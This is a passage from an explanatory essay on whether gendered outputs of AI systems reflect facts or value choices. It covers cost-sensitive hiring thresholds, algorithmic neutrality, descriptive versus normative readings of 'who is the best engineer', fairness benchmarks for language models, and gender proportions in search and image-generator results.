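Johnson's remaining argument is easier to defend. It goes back to the philosopher Richard Rudner, who pointed out in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. Anyone who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Johnson's example is a program that detects human shapes. 75% accuracy would be tolerable if the program switches on office lights, but not if it is supposed to stop a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians.

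In hiring, the argument can be put into numbers. Suppose that a program estimates the probability p that an applicant would succeed as an engineer. The company can make two mistakes. It can hire someone who fails, which is a false positive and costs c_FP, or it can reject someone who would have succeeded, which is a false negative and costs c_FN. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

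- for hiring the applicant, (1 − p) × c_FP
- for rejecting the applicant, p × c_FN

Hiring is the cheaper option when the first amount is smaller than the second, which works out as:

p > c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN)

If rejecting a good candidate is as serious a mistake as making a bad hire, the company should hire anyone whose probability of success is above 0.5. If rejecting a good candidate is four times as serious, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2. If a bad hire is four times as serious, the threshold is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8.

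Here are eight invented applicants, and the number the company would hire at each threshold:

| Applicants | Probabilities of success | Hired at 0.8 | Hired at 0.5 | Hired at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.70, 0.60, 0.55, 0.30 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Women | 0.60, 0.45, 0.35, 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

When the company changes its view of which mistake is worse and lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2, the share of women among the people hired rises from 25% to 50%. The program's estimates stay the same, and the company applies the same threshold to men and women.

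With the lower threshold, about four of the eight people hired would probably fail, compared with one or two of the four hired at 0.5. If hiring someone who fails and rejecting a good engineer are equally bad, the expected harm from hiring all eight is equivalent to 4.2 bad hires, against 2.9 for hiring four. If rejecting a good engineer is four times as bad, the figures are 4.2 and 6.95. The right policy therefore depends on the company's priorities, which can't be derived from the probabilities. The company must also decide whose losses to count, since a rejected engineer loses a career opportunity that may not appear in its accounts.

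If designers don't decide how bad each kind of mistake is, a standard learning method will treat them as equally bad. Elkan (2001) explains in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that standard methods try to maximise accuracy, and when there are two possible answers they implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. That threshold is right only if both mistakes are equally bad. Elkan also points out that it can be rational to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because it would lose so much if the payment were fraudulent.

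The example assumes that the company can hire everyone above the threshold. If it had only two posts, it would hire the two highest-ranked applicants, and the cost ratio would not affect its decision. It would hire the man at 0.70 and then have to choose between a man and a woman who are both at 0.60.

### Can a program just report the probabilities?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor about to inject a child and a vet about to inject a monkey need different levels of confidence in the vaccine, so a scientist who simply declares it "safe" can't serve both. By the same reasoning, the hiring program should report that an applicant has a 0.25 chance of success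 and leave the threshold to the managers.

This is sensible advice, and some of the technical literature supports it. For several common methods, Elkan recommends training the program on the data as they are and bringing in the costs of errors later, when somebody has to make a decision. But developers don't always do this. *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) describes programs that have these costs built into their training. A risk-taking bank and a cautious one would then get different models from the same data, and such a model may accept or reject each customer without giving a probability. Karaca regards these costs as social value judgements, but argues that checking the model's predictions against the correct answers in the test data is still a purely factual step. Someone's values may affect which test data they choose and what score they consider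 good enough, but they shouldn't affect the score.

Johnson grants, at least for the sake of argument, that assigning probabilities might be value-free. But most programs also classify people, rank them or produce an output that settles on one option. This applies especially to gendered outputs. A translation program normally has to write "he" or "she", and an image generator asked for one engineer can't show a 15% probability that the engineer is a woman.

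People may also treat a reported probability as a firm conclusion. Johnson cites evidence that judges' decisions are influenced by risk scores, such as those from COMPAS, an American program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. The example also shows why one standard of fairness may not suit every group. Some researchers have tried to equalise the scores of black and white defendants, because arrest records reflect biased policing. Johnson doubts that the same policy would make sense for men and women, since women commit fewer crimes overall.

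Johnson's conclusion applies directly to the engineer example. Developers have to choose between a program that relies on existing social patterns, and so inherits whatever is wrong with them, and one that abandons those patterns and is worse at predicting how things are now. More data about the existing patterns won't settle which to choose.

### Sterkenburg's reply

Many philosophers who write about machine learning accept Johnson's conclusion. In *Demarcating value demarcation in ML*, the value-free ideal is "dead and buried". Sterkenburg (2026), in *Values in Machine Learning*, agrees that value judgements are inevitable in practice but thinks that some of the arguments for this are too quick. (In a draft from 2024, Sterkenburg had argued more strongly that the limits of evidence do not by themselves make algorithms value-laden.)

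The main objection is that learning methods have epistemic justifications. One standard method takes a set of candidate formulas and picks the one that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. A theorem shows that if the set is simple enough, and there are enough examples, drawn independently from the same source as the future cases, the chosen formula will very probably be almost as accurate as the best one in the set. Simplicity is therefore a condition for a guarantee about accuracy, not just a matter of taste. The proof is valid whether or not the society is sexist. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, has a similar defence. One argument is that people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can be talked into a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

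These general methods still need assumptions about the subject, but those assumptions can also be attempts to get the facts right. Sterkenburg discusses a program from 1989 that learned to read handwritten digits from American zip codes. Its designers built in the assumption that if a detector for a feature such as a pen stroke is useful in one part of the image, it will be useful in every part. This is a claim about shapes that the designers had good reason to believe, and it's hard to find any social value in it.

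Sterkenburg also denies that values automatically fill whatever gap the evidence leaves. If nothing can ultimately justify expecting the future to be like the past, a commitment to equality can't justify it either.

However, other considerations come in as soon as someone builds a working program. The designers of the digit reader measured errors with a formula that suited their training method, which would not have worked with a simple count of misread digits. They used mail that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, which somebody had to judge representative enough. Somebody had also decided that automating zip code reading was worthwhile. Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience belongs with social and ethical values, and does not try to answer Rudner's argument about the consequences of mistakes, which philosophers generally consider the strongest.

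The reply therefore mainly weakens the claim that epistemic and social values are inseparable, and doesn't affect the hiring example. It also shows that calling a program "value-laden" tells us little by itself. The digit reader is value-laden in Sterkenburg's sense, but nobody thinks it is sexist. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) argues that by judging models on huge datasets and powerful computers, researchers have favoured the centralisation of power over privacy and the environment. This may well be right, but it too fails to explain why a chatbot describes engineers as men. Explaining that requires finding a particular choice that changes the gender balance, as the cost ratio did for the eight applicants.

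According to *Limits of value transparency in machine learning*, values can enter when developers formulate the problem, when they decide which errors to risk, and through specification gaming, where a model meets the target its developers set without doing what they intended.

### What would a neutral algorithm be?

Even if value choices are hard to avoid, it still makes sense to complain that a program is biased, and Phillips-Brown (2023) explains why in *Algorithmic neutrality*. On this account, an algorithm is neutral only if its results depend on its aim and not on outside values. A search engine aims to give relevant results, so it isn't neutral if its owner's profits affect the ranking. A hiring program that aims to rank people by their qualifications isn't neutral if their gender, politics or family connections affect their position.

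Phillips-Brown argues that most programs that matter can't be neutral in this sense. Qualification, for example, has several dimensions. If one applicant is the better designer and another is better at running a team, the aim of ranking people by qualification doesn't determine how much each ability should count, so the ranking has to depend on some other value. Vague categories cause the same problem. A program that sorts children in foster care into low, medium and high risk of abuse needs cut-offs, and the aim of identifying high-risk children doesn't determine whether "high" starts at 10%, 20% or 50%.

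Some applicants, though, are better than others on every dimension, and the aim does determine how they rank against each other. Phillips-Brown uses this to distinguish two roles for outside values. They override the aim if the program ranks a less qualified man above a more qualified woman because he is a man. They supplement the aim if they only decide between people whom it leaves tied or impossible to compare, like the man and the woman who both had a probability of 0.60. Developers can avoid overriding, so it is always reasonable to complain about it. They can't avoid supplementing, so there's no point in complaining that it happens, but people can still object to the particular values used. For example, they can criticize a company that always chooses the man when candidates are tied or can't be compared, even though it has never passed over a better candidate.

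Choosing at random doesn't avoid value choices. Phillips-Brown argues this with the example of a newspaper that picks one presidential candidate to interview, and the argument applies equally to gender. Suppose that two women and four men are tied for a job. If the company draws one of the six names at random, a woman gets the job one time in three. If it first tosses a coin to choose between women and men, then draws a name from that group, a woman gets the job half the time, but each man has a smaller chance than each woman. No lottery can give all six people equal chances and also give the two genders equal chances. An image generator that draws engineers "at random" has the same problem, since its developers have to decide whether to sample from photographs on the web, from the workforce or equally from both genders.

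A more modest aim would be local neutrality, which rules out only one kind of value. Developers could ensure that no views about gender, sexist or feminist, affect how a hiring program weighs different abilities. Phillips-Brown thinks this is possible but may not be enough. The weighting might still disadvantage women, and they would have grounds for complaint if another weighting measured qualification just as well. They would not have this complaint if they ranked lower under every weighting. Both sides can therefore check whether the results hold up under other reasonable weightings, and a company that defends its results as a matter of merit should be able to show that they do.

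Neutrality isn't always desirable either. Many photocopiers won't copy banknotes, so they are not neutral, and hardly anyone would want to change that. Phillips-Brown calls neutrality a "false ideal" and argues that people should instead ask which values affect the results and whether those values should.

The definition is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a hiring program, because it depends on knowing what the system is for. A base model's aim is to predict text. If most writers call engineers "he", a model that does the same may be neutral by this definition, even though it repeats the prejudices in its training data. The same "he" is much harder to defend in a translation program when the original gives no gender, because the program's aim is to convey the original. Phillips-Brown takes the aim as given, but acknowledges that it may favour some groups over others. A company that sells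 a general-purpose chatbot has to decide whether the chatbot should answer as most people would, describe the world accurately or avoid stereotypes, and it can't make that decision by appealing to neutrality.

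## The view that it depends on the question: who is the best engineer?

People use the words "Who is the best engineer?" to ask several different questions, and supporters of the third view think that much of the dispute between the other two comes from treating these as one. Some of the questions are descriptive, meaning they are about how the world is, and evidence can settle them. Others are normative, meaning they are about what people should do or value, and answering them requires a stated standard as well as evidence. If a chatbot answers "a man", nobody can tell whether it has reported a fact without knowing which question it was answering.

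| Reading | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Who is the most celebrated engineer? | Prizes, biographies, polls, mentions in the press |
| Who scores highest on a stated measure? | The scores, once someone has picked the measure |
| What gender does the top engineer probably have? | The share of women among engineers, and how skill varies among the men and among the women |
| Which gender is better on average? | Skill scores on one scale from representative groups of men and women |
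| Whom should a company hire? | Evidence about the applicants, and a standard for the job |
| Whom should a picture of an engineer show? | A decision about what the picture is for |

Language models should be fairly good at identifying celebrated engineers, because they learn from text and fame consists largely of what people write. Researchers can check this by auditing which real people the models name. But the answer is a fact about reputation. If journalists ignored women engineers for a century, the most celebrated engineer could easily be a man who was a worse engineer than several forgotten women.

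Stating a measure makes the question "who is the best engineer?" more precise. The questions of who holds the most patents and who got the highest mark in this year's professional exam, for example, have definite answers. Patents may be a poor measure, but once someone has chosen to count them, finding out who has the most requires no further choice.

A company that is hiring chooses from a handful of applicants, not the whole profession. It needs evidence about those people, a standard for the job and, as the example of the eight applicants showed, a view about which mistake is worse.

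A picture is a different case because the engineer in it doesn't exist, so no choice of gender is factually wrong. The request "Draw the best engineer" is underspecified because it doesn't say whether the picture should show the world as it is or as it should be.

That leaves the two readings about gender, which people confuse most often.

### What the share of women can show

Women held 17% of engineering and technology jobs in the UK in 2025, up from around 10% in 2010, according to EngineeringUK's *The Engineering and Technology Workforce* (2026). They held 56% of jobs in all other occupations. The figures come from the Labour Force Survey, whose response rates have been falling for years. EngineeringUK trusts the overall numbers but not small year-to-year changes, and it no longer publishes figures for individual roles. Its definition of engineering and technology jobs is broad, covering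 6.3 million people, or 19% of the workforce. Women's share was almost the same in the United States, at 17.1% in 2024, according to Data USA's *Architecture & engineering occupations*, which covers a much narrower group of jobs.

If skill is distributed identically among male and female engineers, each engineer has the same chance of being the best. If 83% of engineers are men, the probability that the best engineer is a man is therefore 0.83.

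A model that has to guess, and is optimized to be right as often as possible, will therefore answer "man" every time and be right 83% of the time. If it answered "woman" at random in 17% of cases, to match the real proportions, it would be right only about 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²). Maximizing accuracy on each guess removes women from the answers altogether, as in the earlier example of the translation program.

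Unlike a single guess, a long list is unlikely to be all male by chance. The probability that a top ten contains no women is 0.83 to the tenth power, or about 0.16, which is roughly one list in six. For a top twenty the probability is about 0.02, and for a top hundred it is about one in 120 million. The share of women in the profession would therefore not be enough to explain an all-male top hundred.

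The period also matters. With women at 10% of engineers, their share in 2010, the top engineer would be a man with probability 0.90, and about a third of top-ten lists would include no women. Someone who asks about the best engineer of all time is asking about a group with an even smaller share of women.

This does not show that men are better engineers, since the calculation was based on the assumption that they are not. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.83 that the worst engineer in the country is a man. Both extremes usually come from the larger group. Similarly, the best engineer was probably born on a weekday, because five of the seven days are weekdays, but this is not evidence that people born at weekends are worse at engineering.

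The answer changes if men and women differ in their average skill or in how widely their skill varies. To see by how much, suppose that skill follows a bell curve in each group, and set a bar three standard deviations above the average, which about one person in 740 clears. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread. Where the groups differ, the bar here is measured from the group with the lower average or the smaller spread.)

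| Assumption | Women's share of engineers above the bar |
|---|---|
| No difference | 17% |
| Men's skill is 10% more spread out | 8% |
| Women's skill is 10% more spread out | 33% |
| Men's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher | 10% |
| Women's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher | 28% |

Small differences have large effects because so few people are this far from the average. The higher the cutoff, the more a difference in spread matters. If men's skill were 10% more spread out than women's, women would make up only about 2% of engineers more than five standard deviations above the average, a group of about fifteen among the UK's 6.3 million engineers.

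In the last row, women are better engineers than men on average, but 72% of the engineers above the bar are men because there are far more male engineers overall. So "the top engineer is probably a man" and "women are better engineers on average" can both be true. A chatbot that gives the first answer isn't denying the second, though many readers will think it is.

The differences in the table are hypothetical, and employment figures can't show which row is closest to the truth because they count engineers without measuring how good they are. Scores from schoolchildren or the general public wouldn't settle it either, because engineers are the people who chose the subject, finished the training and stayed. If women face extra obstacles, those who remain may be unusually good. But if the obstacles also keep them off the most interesting projects, they may get less chance to improve. The bell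 curve is also an assumption, and it matters most at the extremes, where there are the fewest people to check it against.

There is better evidence about what engineers believe. The LSE post on engineering and merit reports a study that followed men and women who were pursuing engineering careers. Most of the women reported sexist treatment by classmates, professors or supervisors, but still described the profession as a meritocracy. According to the post, engineers of both sexes come to accept that ability may be unequally distributed by gender, and commonly think that recruiting more women lowers quality, despite a great deal of evidence against this. A model can pick up these beliefs from engineers' writing.

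### What makes an engineer "best"

So far skill has been a single number, but Phillips-Brown's point is that someone has to decide how much each ability counts. Suppose engineer A scores 10 for originality and 5 for reliability, while engineer B scores 7 and 9.

If originality has a weight of 0.8 and reliability 0.2:

- A: (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 5) = 9.0
- B: (0.8 × 7) + (0.2 × 9) = 7.4

If originality has a weight of 0.3 and reliability 0.7:

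- A: (0.3 × 10) + (0.7 × 5) = 6.5
- B: (0.3 × 7) + (0.7 × 9) = 8.4

A wins if the weight on originality is above 4/7, or about 0.57, and B wins if it is below. People can agree on all four scores and still disagree about who is better. More facts about A and B won't settle that disagreement. Facts about the job might, because a firm that maintains bridges has good reason to value reliability, while a laboratory that builds prototypes may prefer originality. But the standard then comes from the firm's purpose. The firm could also reject weights and require a reliability score of at least 6, which rules out A, however original A is.

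As in Phillips-Brown's account, a person who is worse than another on every dimension ranks lower whatever the weights. An engineer who scores 6 and 4, for example, comes below both A and B.

The scores raise another difficulty, since nobody can observe originality directly. Researchers must use an observable substitute, such as the number of patents an engineer holds. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) cites Jacobs and Wallach (2021), who argue that fairness tests for language programs often combine different concepts in one measure. Measures of merit can easily do the same. A manager's rating of an engineer may reflect skill, likeability and hours spent in the office, in proportions that the manager couldn't state.

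*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) sets out several ways that social scientists check a measure, and applies them to intelligence tests and to benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. The same checks can be roughly adapted to patent counts as a measure of originality. Content validity is whether patents match what people mean by originality, or mainly reflect which employers can afford patent lawyers. Convergent validity is whether the count agrees with other accepted measures, such as the opinions of colleagues. Predictive validity is whether the count goes along with the results people expect from original engineers. Ecological validity, which matters more for exams, is whether doing well on the test carries over to real work.

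A measure can fail these checks for one gender and pass them for the other. If companies tended to leave women's names off patents for joint work, the patent count would skew a program's results in the same way as the biased manager's ratings.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that even these technical checks involve values, because researchers testing predictive validity must decide which later results are important enough to predict. More fundamentally, in their view, intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone open-minded, for example, describes how they respond to evidence and also praises them for it. "Good engineer" is more openly a term of praise, but it also describes a person's abilities, since a good engineer must be able to design structures that stand up.

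One way to avoid arguing about weights would be to define engineering ability statistically, as intelligence researchers define intelligence with Spearman's *g*. They give people up to fifteen tasks, such as vocabulary questions, visual puzzles and repeating strings of digits, and estimate the hidden factor that would explain why people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. Engineering ability would then be whatever lies behind good performance on many engineering tasks.

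Somebody still has to choose the tasks. A set of mostly design puzzles could produce a different factor from a set of mostly safety checks. Even for intelligence, *g* accounts for no more than about half of the variation in scores, and researchers disagree about how to divide up the narrower abilities that remain. A test's purpose also influences its contents. Binet and Simon designed the first intelligence test in 1905 to identify pupils with learning difficulties, not to rank the most able. I think a statistical definition therefore hides the value choice without removing it. The results are still worth something, because coming top on many differently designed sets of tasks is strong evidence that an engineer is good.

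### "True engineers" and "real men"

The word "engineer" may be ambiguous even before anyone adds "best". Philosophers and psychologists have found that some words for social roles have two separate criteria, one descriptive and one an ideal. They call the concepts behind these words dual character concepts. Guo, Dweck and Markman give the example of "artist". A good artist has the technical abilities, while a true artist is committed to the values that art stands for. People readily accept that someone can be an artist by one criterion and not the other. "A good bus driver" sounds fine, but "a true bus driver" sounds odd, because people don't normally associate driving a bus with special values.

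A person can meet either criterion without meeting the other. In an example from Phillips and Plunkett (2023), a person is devoted to pursuing empirical knowledge but doesn't do a scientist's usual work, perhaps because she hasn't had the training. People can call her a scientist or deny that she is one, depending on which criterion they prioritise, and this doesn't mean the concept is defective. *Jack is a True Scientist* argues that the ideal consists of a commitment to fulfil an idealised version of the role's function. Knobe's *In a Deeper Sense* adds that people may deny that someone holds a status "in a deeper sense" when that person gained it by illegitimate means.

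If "engineer" works like "scientist", the best engineer could be the most skilled one, or the one who lost their job for refusing to sign off an unsafe bridge. A chief engineer appointed through family connections might not count at all. The experiments on artists and scientists don't settle whether "engineer" works this way, and it may be closer to "bus driver". But a model's training text probably contains both uses, unlabelled. Bordonaba Plou has studied the corresponding phrases "good scientist" and "true scientist" in a large collection of English text.

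Words for gender can be evaluative too. The title of Leslie (2015), *Hillary Clinton Is the Only Man in the Obama Administration*, comes from a remark an acquaintance made in 2010. The acquaintance knew who was in the government. The remark insulted both the men, by implying that they were weak and ineffectual, and Clinton, by implying that she was not really a woman.

This complicates the view that gendered outputs reflect facts. If people sometimes use "man" to mean "tough and effective", part of the link between men and leadership in a model's training text comes from praise or abuse, not from who holds which job. The remark about Clinton is striking only because people normally use the word differently, so that part is probably small.

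### Sorting tests by the question they contain

The same confusion affects tests for measuring bias. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) divides these tests into three kinds. Descriptive tests concern the world as it is and have reasonably objective answers. Normative tests concern the world as it should be, so their designers need to state the values behind the correct answers. Correlation tests don't specify which of the two they concern. A typical one has models complete "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as", and compares the jobs. The prompts don't specify whether the answers should reflect the actual workforce, so if a model gives women more nursing jobs, the test can't show whether it is describing that workforce or repeating a prejudice.

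Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that more than half were correlation tests. In 32 of them, the ideal model was one that treated all groups the same. That is the wrong standard for some questions. For example, the military draft in the United States applies to men but not women, and a model that denies this in order to be fair is factually wrong.

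They therefore built eight new sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions, four descriptive and four normative. The descriptive sets cover religion, occupations, American discrimination law and asylum. The normative sets cover harmful assumptions, offensive statements, efforts to recruit under-represented groups and cultural appropriation. In each set, the correct answer to half of the questions names one of two groups, and the correct answer to the other half treats them alike.

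Two of the sets show the division especially clearly because both rest on similar employment statistics. In the descriptive set, a model has to identify which group is over-represented in an occupation, and in the normative set, it has to judge whether there should be a greater effort to recruit a group. The figures are enough to answer the first question, but for the second, Wang and colleagues had to adopt a rule that favours more recruitment if a job pays more than 1.25 times the median wage and a disadvantaged group's share of it is less than three quarters of the group's share of all employment. Someone who opposes affirmative action could reject all the resulting answers without disputing any of the figures.

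They scored the models in two ways:

- difference awareness = correct group named ÷ all questions where the groups differ
- contextual awareness = correct group named ÷ (correct group named + questions where the model named a group but should have treated both alike)

Suppose a model correctly names the group in 600 of the 1,000 questions where there is a difference, and wrongly names a group in 300 of the 1,000 where there isn't. Its difference awareness is 0.60, and its contextual awareness is 600 ÷ 900, or 0.67. Random guessing would score about 0.33 on both. A model that always treats groups alike would score zero for difference awareness but do very well on most of the older tests.

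In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models on the questions. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored between 0.95 and 1 on two popular older fairness tests, but rarely reached 0.75 on the new ones. Models with better general knowledge had higher contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling models to avoid bias nearly always lowered their difference awareness. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would reply, after this instruction, that neither men nor women were. Instructions to take group differences seriously raised difference awareness on the normative questions, but also made models report differences where there were none.

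These results support the third view on factual questions, because a single rule of equal treatment gets some of them wrong. They support it less on normative questions, where a low score may only mean that a model doesn't share the designers' values. Wang and colleagues recognise this and advise people to choose the sets that suit their purpose rather than average the scores. They also admit that some older tests were hard to classify and that reasonable people might have sorted them differently. All the scores combine gender with race, religion and other characteristics, so they don't show how well the models handle gender alone.

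It's also unclear why models do badly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, answer the normative questions in two steps, first deciding whether group differences mattered and then choosing an answer. This method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. But most models gave very one-sided answers at the first step, often judging that differences mattered in nearly every question of a set. In two of the four sets, giving them the correct judgement instead of the opposite one hardly changed their final answers. Separating the steps seems to help, but the models may not be using the first answer to reach the second.

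### The same candidates, two questions

If the third view is right, a good model should answer differently when asked what will happen and when asked what ought to happen. Bhargava and colleagues tested this with 697 scenarios, each about two people with identical qualifications, one from a historically privileged group and the other from a disadvantaged one. They asked six models who was likely to get the better outcome and, separately, who should get it. Because discrimination is well documented, a model could reasonably predict that the privileged person would do better and still recommend treating the two alike.

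The score is the share of "should" questions on which the model treated the two people equally, minus the same share for "likely" questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.52, so both clearly distinguished between the two kinds of question. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14, or 0.02 without an instruction to pick one candidate, because it tended to treat people equally on both kinds. Equal treatment on "likely" questions may sometimes be sensible caution about making a prediction, but it lowers the score just as a failure to distinguish the questions would.

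In hiring, the average score across the six models was zero. This result is hard to interpret because the "should" question in hiring came with an instruction to select one candidate, so a model could treat the candidates equally only by disobeying. When the models did choose, all six favoured the candidate listed first. With this order effect averaged out, they leaned towards the disadvantaged candidate. The lean can't be attributed to gender, because the candidates in a pair usually differed in several characteristics at once, such as race, gender and age.

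Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, make a similar division between objective and subjective questions, using 19 American statistics such as employment and income. For the objective questions they wanted accuracy, and for the subjective ones they wanted answers spread evenly across groups. They proved that a model can't maximise both on the same questions. With two possible answers, if a proportion *a* of the model's answers is correct, the highest possible score for evenness is:

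−*a* log₂ *a* − (1 − *a*) log₂ (1 − *a*)

Evenness can reach its maximum of 1 if half the answers are correct, but it can't exceed 0.47 if 90% are correct, and it must be 0 if all of them are. This limit applies only when both standards are applied to the same question, a condition people overlook when they quote it as a general conflict between truth and fairness. Huang and colleagues applied the two standards to separate questions, and GPT-4o answered 95.6% of the objective questions about gender correctly and scored 98.4 out of 100 for fairness on the subjective ones.

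Huang and colleagues' way of sorting the questions is open to challenge, however. In one scenario they call "subjective", a security guard has to judge which of four people is least likely to have been involved in a recent shoplifting incident. The question is about what happened, even though the guard knows far too little to answer it. They want an even spread of answers because they think group statistics shouldn't count against individuals. That value is defensible, but it comes from them rather than from the wording of the question.

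### Does "it depends" avoid the issue?

Critics can object that separating the possible readings of a question doesn't settle which one a model should use. Most users don't say which reading they have in mind, and the model still has to produce something. An image generator, for example, has to produce a specific picture. If its developers must choose a default, they face the same argument between facts and values, which the third view has only postponed.

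The objection holds for defaults. Suppose a thousand people each ask for one picture of an engineer. A generator that always shows the most likely gender will draw 1,000 men. One that matches the British workforce will draw about 830, and one that gives each gender an equal chance will draw about 500. All three rules are compatible with the official figure of 17%, so the figure doesn't determine which rule to use. Somebody has to make a value choice, a point the third view shares with the second.

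But the choice is easier to make, and to criticise, once the purpose is known. Illustrations for a report on the current workforce should probably match its mix of men and women, but a poster encouraging schoolchildren to consider engineering doesn't need to. Neither purpose is a reason to draw only men, even though "man" is the best single guess about an unknown engineer.

What people usually mean by a question is also a factual matter, which developers could settle with user research. Someone who types "who is the best engineer?" into a chatbot may nearly always want the names of famous engineers rather than a guess about gender. Developers would still have to decide separately whether the chatbot should give people what they expect.

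A model often doesn't need to choose for the user. When a request leaves the standard open, Wang and colleagues recommend designs that let the user decide, as Google Translate does when it offers both translations. A chatbot can do much the same in a sentence by naming the most celebrated engineers and adding that a different standard would give different names. An image generator can show several engineers. These designs take up some of the user's time, so they make more sense when the answer depends on how the request is interpreted.

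Insisting on a single answer doesn't necessarily reveal what a model "really thinks", either. In the hiring test, the candidates' qualifications did not differ, and when the six models had to choose, they tended to pick the first name on the list. A user who insisted on an answer might have mistaken that choice for a judgement of merit.

The charge of evasion does apply to a chatbot that gives the same noncommittal reply to every question. "What share of engineers are women?" has a definite answer once the user names a country and a year. For the UK in 2025, it is 17%. A model that refuses to give the figure, or claims that men and women are equally represented, treats a descriptive question as a normative one.

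## Do the outputs match the real proportions of men and women?

Researchers can compare the share of women in a thousand generated pictures of engineers with the real share in the profession. A single picture isn't enough, because some engineers are men and some are women, so either would be accurate. If the shares match, that supports the view that gendered outputs reflect facts. If the outputs are more lopsided than the workforce, or lean the other way, that is evidence against it.

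### Compared with what?

Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026), in *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, searched Google Images for the parliaments of 56 countries. They added the word "person" to their searches to avoid pictures of buildings, and used software to identify the men and women in 6,363 images. For lower or single chambers, women made up an average of 29.2% of the people in each picture. That is close to women's actual share of parliamentary seats worldwide (26.7%), or slightly above it, but far below their share of the population, which is about half. Both comparisons are correct, and counting more pictures would not determine which one matters.

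Researchers compare outputs with four main benchmarks: labour statistics, public beliefs about who does a job, existing pictures and texts, and an equal split between men and women. Suppose that women make up 30% of the people in a job, the public thinks the figure is 20%, and 10% of online photographs of the job show women. An image generator that shows women 20% of the time matches public belief. It shows women less often than their share of the workforce or an equal split would require, but twice as often as the photographs it learned from. Researchers could therefore correctly report that it widens or narrows the gender gap, depending on the benchmark they use.

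Even labour statistics require some judgement. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) compared pictures of "cleaners" with American data, in which women are about 29% of janitors and 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners. They used a combined figure of 46%. For "scientist" they used 48%, but women are only about 20% of physicists, compared with about 75% of psychologists. If a generator produced only physicists for "scientist", and about 20% of them were women, it would match the real proportion for physicists but would appear to have left out more than half of the women.

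Averages can also hide errors. In Rohrbach and colleagues' search results, 20 of the 84 chambers had too few women in their pictures and 21 had too many. When they repeated the search in 11 countries, each extra percentage point of women in a chamber was associated with only half a point more in the pictures. The overall average was about right, but the pictures showed smaller differences between parliaments than really exist.

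Outputs can also reflect a country's level of gender inequality without matching its real proportions of men and women. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched Google Images for the local word for "person", first in 37 countries and three months later in 52. Women are about half of the population almost everywhere, but the results ranged from about 90% men in Hungary and Turkey to about 30% in Belgium. The share of men tended to be higher in countries that scored worse on an index of gender inequality, with a correlation of about 0.50 in the 52-country sample.

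### Pictures

The usual way of comparing the gender split in pictures with the split in real jobs comes from research on image search. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) collected the top 100 Google image results for each of 45 occupations. Three paid workers labelled each picture, and the researchers compared the proportions of men and women with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The pictures were close to the real proportions, but they slightly exaggerated whichever gender was in the majority, although the evidence for this was weak, and showed slightly too few women overall. An occupation with equal numbers of men and women would have had about 45% women in its pictures. Both distortions lowered the share of women in male-dominated jobs, while in female-dominated jobs they roughly cancelled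 out.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *Online images amplify gender bias*. They took the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 occupations and social roles, and scored each category from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). For the 685 occupations they could match with official American figures, the average score was 0.08 (54% men) in the workforce and 0.15 (57.5% men) in the pictures, a modest gap.

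They also compared the pictures with a word embedding of Google News. The pictures had stronger gender associations than the text, both for categories that leaned towards women and for those that leaned towards men. One likely reason is that a doctor's gender is easier to leave out of a sentence than a photograph. The size of the difference between pictures and text depends partly on how the text scores are scaled, since an embedding doesn't contain shares of people, but the pictures still had stronger associations under other scalings. Compared with public opinion in a survey of 2,500 people, the pictures were slightly more male, and the text was less male by a larger margin.

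An image generator that copied the proportions of men and women in such photographs, adding no skew of its own, would show somewhat more men than the workforce contains. Some generators show a much larger excess of men. Gupta and Brown made 8,000 pictures with four versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of free image generators, and used a program to classify the people in them as men or women.

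| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Women in the pictures, lowest and highest of four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 4% | 0–3% |
| Engineer | 16% | 3–4% |
| Programmer | 22% | 0–3% |
| Scientist | 48% | 1–18% |
| Teacher | 74% | 17–55% |
| Social worker | 82% | 20–55% |
| Hair stylist | 92% | 30–48% |

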